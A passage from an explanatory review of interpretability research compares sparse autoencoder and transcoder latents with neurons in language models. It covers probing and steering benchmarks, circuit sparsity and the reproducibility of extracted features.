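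Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had a practical reason for the change. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a reader's summary of their post, they tested probes on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that hadn't appeared in the training data. They had hoped a probe using a few interpretable SAE latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But ordinary linear probes on the full activations did almost perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

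### 113 classification tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of latents as classifiers. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded the activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the full activations and four other standard classifiers.

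One study tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would improve test scores. For each of 113 tasks, it simulated a practitioner who chose the method that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing by test score would have been unfair, because someone who tries enough probes will get a lucky one. The practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

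Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. The SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these settings, although latents might be expected to help most when data are poor, because a few meaningful numbers give a classifier less room to fit noise than thousands of raw activations.

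They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the sentences were translated into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study that used activations from every token in a text had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using every token.

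| What the SAE probe could use | What the baseline could use | Share of tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each latent over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the gain in the middle row disappeared once the baseline could use the other tokens too.

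### Steering against a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE latents, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the researchers combined them with a harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any score gives zero overall, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

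Asking the model to include a concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive. In a second test, which measured how well each method detected a concept in a text, methods that find one direction from labelled examples did best. One of these subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

That difference of averages is a direction in activation space, and so are the weights of a logistic regression. The comparisons therefore count against the directions that SAEs find, but not against using directions as units. We learn even less about units from prompting, because it changes the model's behaviour without dividing the network into parts.

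### Replies for the dictionaries

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs because it used poor labels. They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts by topic, such as "baseball". They gave a latent a tag if it fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others, then kept the 50 best matches that passed a test of the latent's effect on the model's output. They also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas the original benchmark used the same strength for all of them.

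On several of the websites, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting. On the score that measures only whether the output includes the concept, it nearly matched prompting. The comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it looks, because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have done so too. Choosing the 50 best matches also favors the SAE by leaving out concepts for which it has no good latent.

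The study shows that a low score can come from a bad label or a badly chosen strength as well as from a bad unit. Improvements to the dictionaries have helped less. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones tended to score slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The stronger reply is that dictionaries are meant for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which these tests don't measure. Latents revealed such concepts in Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaking.

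Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets by examining SAE latents. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar test, including many that were labelled grammatical. They checked 1,000 sentences with three language models, and the majority vote disagreed with about 25% of the labels. In a set of human and AI texts, another latent responded mainly to full stops, which led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In both cases they later got the same clue from logistic regression, so they don't count these findings as an advantage for SAEs.

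Their conclusion may be a little harsh, since it is easier to find a problem with a second method when you already know what to look for. But the second method's success shows that the clue was available without a dictionary. A fairer test would hide a flaw in a dataset or a model and give one group of researchers a dictionary and another group simpler tools, without telling either group what to look for.

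### Does usefulness settle what is real?

A network may have units of its own even if different units suit different purposes. A programmer may sensibly look at blocks of memory to find out why a program is slow and at variables to fix a wrong answer, but the program has variables in either case.

However, a network has no source code that would settle which units are right. Even a program's source code can't be fully recovered from the compiled program. A compiler may turn y = x + x and y = 2 × x into the same instruction, and nobody who has only the compiled program can tell which line the programmer wrote. But anyone can tell that the program doubles x. Likewise, a defender of real units can claim as facts whatever all the equally good descriptions have in common.

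In the French contract example, a defender of a single correct set of units would look at how later layers use the activations. If one later neuron reads the French direction and another reads the legal direction, the network treats French and legal as separate parts. But suppose a neuron reads along (0.14, 0.99) and fires only above 6. The French novel and the English contract both give readings of about 3.5 and the French contract gives 7.1, so this neuron fires only for French contracts. "French contract" is then a part that the network uses. A layer could feed all three neurons, in which case both dictionaries describe something real and neither is the only correct one.

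This test won't always give a unique answer. If later layers treat all compass headings alike, the plane is the unit and the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues call SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms, and recommend looking for what stays the same when conditions change. They cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can differ in their individual features but match in the subspaces those features span, and that models of different sizes can use the same algorithm with different components. Agreement between methods is not proof, because they might all share a bias.

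The different requirements of classifying, steering and editing also don't rule out real units. Joshi and colleagues note that identifying every individual unit meets the weaker requirements of the other tasks too, so the same units could be used for all three. Layers and subspaces might then be simpler descriptions of the same facts, and their usefulness would not be evidence against the individual units.

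The task comparisons also don't test very directly whether a network has real units. Joshi and colleagues say SAE probes failed on new kinds of text because the training data didn't identify the right features. But the same data didn't identify units for logistic regression either, and logistic regression usually generalised better. Joshi and colleagues also say classification requires almost no knowledge of the units, so even if a network had real features, a probe that ignored them might still do well. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the true features might give only a mild advantage. Their result with very little data counts most against SAEs, because the right units should have helped most there.

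Editing would be a harder test, because changing one fact while leaving related facts alone requires separate access to each. If the units mixed those facts, editing one would damage the others.

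## Are extracted features easier to read than neurons?

The field moved from neurons to latents mainly for readability, which a classifier's score does not measure. Most of the early evidence came from two Anthropic studies, published in October 2023 and May 2024. They compared latents with neurons directly and found latents far easier to read. Studies from 2026 found much smaller differences, and neurons did better on some measures.

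### Blind ratings in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues started with 512 neurons and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They left out 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then scored latents and neurons on the 14-point rubric without knowing which was which.

They suspected that earlier work, including their own, had relied too much on the passages that activate a unit most strongly, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic in those passages. So they divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored how well samples from each interval fit the label suggested by the whole range. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median interval from a latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

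Latents did better than neurons on two automated tests. In the first, Claude's explanations predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons. In the second, Claude used the explanations to judge whether a unit makes a given output token more likely. It averaged 74% accuracy for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The dictionary found readable latents that do not match any readable neuron, such as the one for Arabic. When the researchers searched every neuron's 20 strongest examples for Arabic script, only one neuron had any, and only in one example. The neuron whose activity most resembled the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons, so someone who studied neurons one by one would have missed it.

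The gap between 12 points and 0 is too large to blame on the rater possibly recognising latents by their style. But the model was unusually small, with only 512 neurons, compared with about 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

In the same year, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They applied OpenAI's automatic scoring to small Pythia models and compared latents with random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream, and directions found by two older statistical methods. The latents scored higher, though their advantage shrank in the later layers. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, so this result is only weak evidence that latents are easier to read than neurons.

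### A production model and the Golden Gate Bridge

*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained its dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream includes the output of every earlier MLP, so the latents might have just duplicated earlier neurons, making the dictionaries unnecessary. To check, the researchers took a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary and correlated each with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means that it accounts for at most 9% of the variance in the latent.

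They also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. When they used Claude 3 Opus to score 100 of each for interpretability, the latents scored significantly higher on average.

The 82% shows that most latents are not copies of neurons, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to them. Suppose a neuron fires on 12% of tokens, and a latent fires on 1% of tokens, always while the neuron is firing. If we treat both as on or off, their correlation is only 0.27. A latent that isolates one of the things a neuron responds to could therefore be among the 82%. The figure also counts every latent equally, although some fire far more often than others.

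The best-known result from this study is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and it fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

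A second latent fires on many kinds of error in code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable. Holding it at a high value made the model report an error in code that had none. Holding it at a strongly negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

In both cases the researchers chose the label by looking at when the latent fires, and the label also predicted what the latent does. This is good evidence that these latents are meaningful, but not evidence against neurons, because the researchers did not try steering the model with one. Ten times the maximum is also far outside the model's normal range.

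### How many units a circuit needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and SAE latents by the number of units needed to reproduce a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject-verb agreement, in which "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" for "is". Their measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They kept the k most influential units, set all the others to their average values, and calculated

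faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m_none is the result with every unit at its average. If the full model gives 5, the circuit 4.6 and no units at all 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also did the reverse and set only the circuit's units to their averages. If m then falls to 1.2, the same formula gives 0.05, so the circuit had contained almost everything that mattered.

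In earlier comparisons of this kind, neurons had needed much larger circuits than latents. Arora and colleagues made two changes that closed the gap.

Earlier work had treated the MLP's output vector as the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, each a mixture of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Much of the neurons' poor results in earlier comparisons therefore came from using the output vector in their place.

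Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each unit's influence, replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP (relevance patching). Integrated Gradients, which researchers had mostly used, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. It needs many passes through the network and can be noisy. RelP needs one backward pass. It treats the network as linear near the current input by holding some quantities fixed, such as the attention pattern and the scale of each normalisation step.

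RelP also halves the credit wherever the network multiplies two numbers. For example, a gated neuron with a gate value of 4 and an "up" total of 3 has an activation of 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a credit of 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 24. Halving gives each 6, so the credits add up to the activation.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, and neurons were about as sparse as SAE latents. The researchers measured this on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the linear approximation. They also found support for the result in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. All the SAEs were of one type and eight times as wide as the layer, and the behaviour was simple.

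A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so Arora and colleagues also tried to interpret one. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP returned 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital, and the groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except the "state" neurons changed the model's top answer.

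Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. The researchers varied the neuron only between zero and twice its normal activation. This is a closer counterpart to the Golden Gate experiment than anything available in 2024.

But they chose those 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and they did not use the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

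### Neurons that work in groups

Researchers chose subject-verb agreement and state capitals as behaviours to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a behaviour in advance. They ran 10 million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to sort them into groups they call communities.

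They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts. Removing a group had to change the model's prediction substantially. Removing the other neurons in its layers, except a few that are influential on almost every prompt, had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Finally, removing all the neurons in those layers except those few had to affect the prediction, since otherwise the second test would prove nothing about the group.

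One group of six neurons, in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total, makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on random prompts ending in "an", and keeping only those six and four of the ever-present neurons gave 0.053.

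On prompts where the group passed the tests, removing any one of its six neurons had almost no effect, because the others compensated. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The result supports explaining the network in terms of neurons, but with groups of neurons as the unit.

A group could explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This standard is lenient because the model has 32 layers. When Shilov and colleagues required a group to explain at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%. Most of the groups also perform simple tasks. Of those that a language model classified, 42% complete common phrases and under 4% retrieve facts or calculate.

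The method misses computations that extend over several tokens, and at each setting of the clustering algorithm it puts each neuron in only one group. The true share of behaviours that a few neurons can explain may therefore be higher. The study did not look for groups of latents in the same way, so it can't show which kind of unit would explain more prompts.

### Latents that copy single neurons

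In the most detailed comparison so far, published in October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders provide that the MLP's own neurons don't. They found that many transcoder latents were copies of single neurons.

A latent reads one direction and writes along another. A gated neuron also writes along one direction but reads two, one for its gate total g and one for its "up" total u. When both totals are large, the activation is close to g × u, and the input direction that raises it fastest is u times the gate weights plus g times the up weights. If g and u are both 3, this is three times the sum of the two sets of weights. If g is 3 and u is −3, it is three times the difference between the up weights and the gate weights. The neuron's positive and negative activations therefore have different reading directions.

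Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match this close is very unlikely to arise by chance. The match is still only partial, since at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of the latent's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

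They found a distinct cluster of such latents in most of the transcoders. The next table uses the 0.7 threshold and averages over the second half of each model's layers.

| Model | Neuron copies as a share of the dictionary | Neuron copies as a share of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% |
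| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |

In most rows, copied neurons make up a much larger share of active latents than of the dictionary because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. So a count of latents, like the 82% for Claude 3 Sonnet, can make neurons look less important than they are on an ordinary token. But the figures vary widely, and copied neurons account for most late-layer activity in only some of these transcoders. With the 0.6 threshold, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, their share of active latents ranged from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

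How strongly a neuron activates also predicts very well whether the latent that copies it is on, but the latent fires only about a third as often. The latent is in effect the same neuron with a higher threshold, which fits the evidence that a neuron's strongest activations matter most.

Some well-known latents track neurons too. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that peak at particular positions in a line of text, like those that Gurnee and colleagues used to study line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At one layer, seven of the eight clearest examples tracked a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found latents that copy the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified as doing addition. Removing the contributions of these latents cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

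### Matching the activations or matching the behaviour

To compare neurons with latents on equal terms, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen strongest neuron poles in each layer on every token and zeroed the rest. They then tested how well this sparse MLP could replace the original.

Unexplained variance measures how much of an MLP's output an imitation misses. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the imitation measures how much its behaviour changes. These two measures can disagree. Suppose an MLP outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. An imitation that outputs (10, 0) misses just 1% of the squared length but loses the only number later layers use. One that outputs (0, 1) misses 99% but leaves the model's behaviour intact.

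Transcoders did much better than the neurons on unexplained variance. Without any correction, the neurons did badly on both unexplained variance and KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B, and their unexplained variance was worse than that of always predicting the average output. After the researchers trained one linear map per layer to adjust the neurons' combined output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, both in this model and in the others they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

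The comparison was a little unfair to the transcoders, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, but they describe no such training for the transcoders. Training on the model's final output had also made a large difference when Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with their decomposition of the weights. A short round of the same training for the transcoders might close or reverse the gap.

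The next test checked whether the transcoder responds to small input changes as the MLP does. If an MLP computes 2x, a latent that always outputs 2 matches it perfectly at x = 1, but at x = 1.1 the MLP outputs 2.2 and the latent still outputs 2. The Jacobian is the table of a model's responses to small input changes, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two Jacobians by treating each as a long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between them.

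| Part of the Gemma 3 4B transcoder (layer 22) | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All latents | about 0.3 |
| Only the latents that copy neurons | about 0.3 |
| All the other latents | about 0.05 |

So the copies account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP, and that agreement is weak. In late layers, the strongest neurons matched the MLP at least as well without any correction. This is the study's best evidence that most of the other latents don't describe what the MLP does. But the test covers only tiny changes to the input, so a latent that responds correctly to large changes could still fail it.

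The researchers also checked whether the same latents reappeared when they retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In the first transcoders they tested, TopK transcoders with 32,000 latents, about 9,800 latents had a close match in the second run, and 78% of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, roughly the number of neuron poles in the layer (20,480), and 48% of those were copies of neurons.

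With JumpReLU transcoders, by contrast, 67,000 of 262,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 were copies of neurons. At least 54,000 recurring latents therefore match no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what these are. That weakens their claim that copied neurons are the only consistent structure transcoders learn, particularly because the Gemma transcoders in the first table are also JumpReLU transcoders.

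In the TopK runs, the latents that weren't copies often stayed close to their random starting directions. When the researchers instead started every latent at a neuron's reading direction, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of latents whose reading direction had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Two dictionaries with very different units can therefore reach the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

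### Rare word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. Neurons matched or beat the latents in all nine model-dictionary pairs. For Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged 0.877 and the best single latent 0.849, where 0.5 is guessing. With 16 units each, neurons scored 0.919 and latents 0.907. Latents still have a clear advantage for rare and specific concepts.

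Most of the tasks on which latents did better involved detecting pairs of words, so the researchers collected 1,500 pairs, such as "social security", from web text. For each pair, they used a probe on a single neuron or a single latent to separate passages containing the pair from passages containing only one of the two words. They also checked whether the passage that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the pair.

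| Units | Average probe score, first layer | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder latents | 0.992 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, neurons in its expert blocks | 0.902 | 20.1% |

The neurons have high probe scores, but their strongest examples are almost always about something else. Both can be true because the probe is given only a few kinds of text. A neuron that fires on "social security" and on a thousand unrelated phrases can separate "social security" from "social club" and "airport security" quite well, but its strongest activation will probably fall on one of the other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found this with compound words in 2023, and it means a good probe score does not prove that a unit represents the concept.

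The 75.6% figure comes from one transcoder in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. On Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder had probe scores similar to those of the Matryoshka version, but only 2.6% of its strongest examples contained the pair. So the advantage depends on how researchers train the dictionary. The last row suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons, can have neurons for particular word pairs.

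It is less certain that the model itself uses a separate unit for each pair, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far it represents the concepts behind these latents. They found one more case in which latents were clearer than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in the same layer but no neuron dedicated to red. The transcoder had latents for red that combined two to four neurons.

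### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different places in the network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared latents in the residual stream with neurons in earlier MLPs. A residual stream vector sums contributions from many layers, including attention, so a single neuron is unlikely to match a direction there. A transcoder imitates one MLP, so its latents can easily match that MLP's neurons. Both results can be right, and one can't be predicted from the other.

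Depth matters too. Latents that copy neurons are less common in early layers (22% of active latents in the first half of Gemma 3 4B), and the word-pair test covered only the first six layers. Early layers have to recognise an enormous number of token combinations, so we would expect their neurons to share jobs. The MLP that Bricken and colleagues studied was the only one in its model, so it had to do this work as well as everything else, which may partly explain why its neurons scored so badly.

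Neurons have also changed since the 2023 model, whose ReLU neurons activated in only one direction. Most recent models use gated neurons, which can activate positively or negatively. Rating a gated neuron as a single unit mixes the passages from both directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored each direction separately. Anthropic disclosed little about the design of Claude 3 Sonnet, so it is unclear whether this mixing affected the comparison of 100 latents with 100 neurons.

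The comparison can also depend on which activations are tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured readability with sort evals, the passage-sorting test described earlier. When the judge model received only the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse.

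Studies can sample the whole range of activation strengths in different ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski sorted a unit's firings by strength and split them into ten groups of equal size. If 900 out of 1,000 firings are weaker than a tenth of the maximum, nine of the ten examples come from these weak firings. Bricken and colleagues split the scale of strength into equal steps, which would put the same weak firings in about one interval in eleven. Their test therefore gave weak activations less weight, but neurons still failed it. Weak activations can explain why neurons do worse in the 2026 study, but probably not their median score of 0 in the 2023 study.

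Ratings and circuits measure different things. Bricken and colleagues asked whether a person could describe a unit, while Arora and colleagues asked how few units could reproduce a behaviour. A circuit of 200 neurons would count as sparse even if nobody could describe any of them. Cammarata's audit and the study that followed it are closer to Bricken and colleagues' question, since they tested descriptions of neurons. They found most neurons readable, but did not run the same tests on latents.

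### Comparisons still to run

The obvious experiment is to repeat the blind rating on a recent model, with raters scoring gated neuron poles and transcoder latents from the same MLP, over the same range of activations, in early and late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation and measured readability only with automated judges. These judges may sort passages well enough, but they could miss the same things as the models that write the labels.

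Latents should also get the treatment that helped neurons, which would mean training a transcoder briefly on the model's final output before comparing KL divergence, and searching for communities of latents in the same 10 million prompts. Arora and colleagues ask, in turn, that anyone who proposes a new dictionary method report how it compares with the MLP's neurons, a comparison that researchers who trace circuits had often left out.

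The largest gap in the evidence is on mixture-of-experts models. Most leading open models now have this design, but the 13 transcoders in the main comparison all come from dense models, in which every neuron is available on every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against narrow transcoders, those with fewer than four latents per neuron. They think this width requirement makes transcoders impractical for mixture-of-experts models because those models have so many neurons. Their evidence on such models is preliminary. They also compared only two cross-layer transcoders, both narrow. Anthropic's attribution graphs are built with cross-layer transcoders, so that method has not been thoroughly tested against neurons.

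## Do repeated extractions find the same features?

If a dictionary lists features that the network uses, a second careful extraction from the same layer should return mostly the same features. If it doesn't, either an extraction failed or the layer has no fixed set of features to find. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the transcoder latents that recur across extractions are copies of neurons, but the largest reproducibility tests used SAEs.

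### The same data and a different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 7 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the directions the latents read and once on the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

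Only 42% of latents passed the test, and only 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The test is not especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but a match this close is still far beyond chance.

The latents without a partner got lower scores on average for their automatic labels, but they were not all noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. So a single run misses some features that a person could easily interpret.

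The share of latents found by only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight, and the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero.

Agreement also depended on how they trained the SAEs. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents in TopK SAEs, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These effects help explain why earlier work was more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Paulo and Belrose attribute the earlier figures, some above 90%, to smaller dictionaries and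 ReLU.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one run reappeared in the other 95. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared SAE designs and found that how often latents reappeared varied between them.

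| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The designs that reconstruct best tend to be less stable, but reconstruction quality doesn't fully account for the differences in stability. The ReLU SAE and the sparser TopK SAE explain about the same share of the variance, yet the ReLU SAE is clearly more stable, though it uses nearly three times as many latents per token.

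Unstable latents also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents and, because unstable latents fire more rarely, four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The automatic labels of unstable latents often described fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often described phrases and broader meanings.

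SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable latents, although many latents still got plausible labels. Checking reproducibility can therefore reveal a failure that label scores miss.

Other studies disagree about which designs are stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report that TopK SAEs on language-model activations had an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents and were more consistent than the standard design. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average of only 0.53 for ReLU SAEs in CLIP, a model that links images and text.

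Some of the conflict arises because studies summarize similarity differently. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, a study that averaged them would report 0.80, while a study that counted pairs above 0.7 would report 75%. Studies also differ in which latents they count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out any latent whose reading and writing directions barely agree. So it makes little sense to quote one percentage for how reproducible SAEs are.

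### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight ReLU SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching.

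Leask and colleagues call a latent from the larger SAE novel if it carries information that the smaller one lacks. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE should improve the reconstruction. If the smaller SAE already has the information, they call the latent a reconstruction latent, and adding it makes the reconstruction worse because the information is counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and the others tended to worsen it.

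The SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" latent fires than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Adding all the larger SAE's latents that lacked a close match in the smaller SAE cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

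Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in instead. Leask and colleagues linked each one to the similar latents in the smaller SAE, then replaced each linked group at once. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, they turned one SAE into the next larger one step by step, and the error fell on average at both stages.

The small dictionary is "incomplete" in that it leaves out some information altogether. It also describes other things too coarsely. The largest dictionary may be incomplete too, since the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

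A different random start alone probably doesn't explain the novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match. This control works much better for their ReLU SAEs, which are the more stable kind, than it would for a large TopK dictionary.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as if each were a combination of them. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in one of their dictionaries rather than on activation vectors. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

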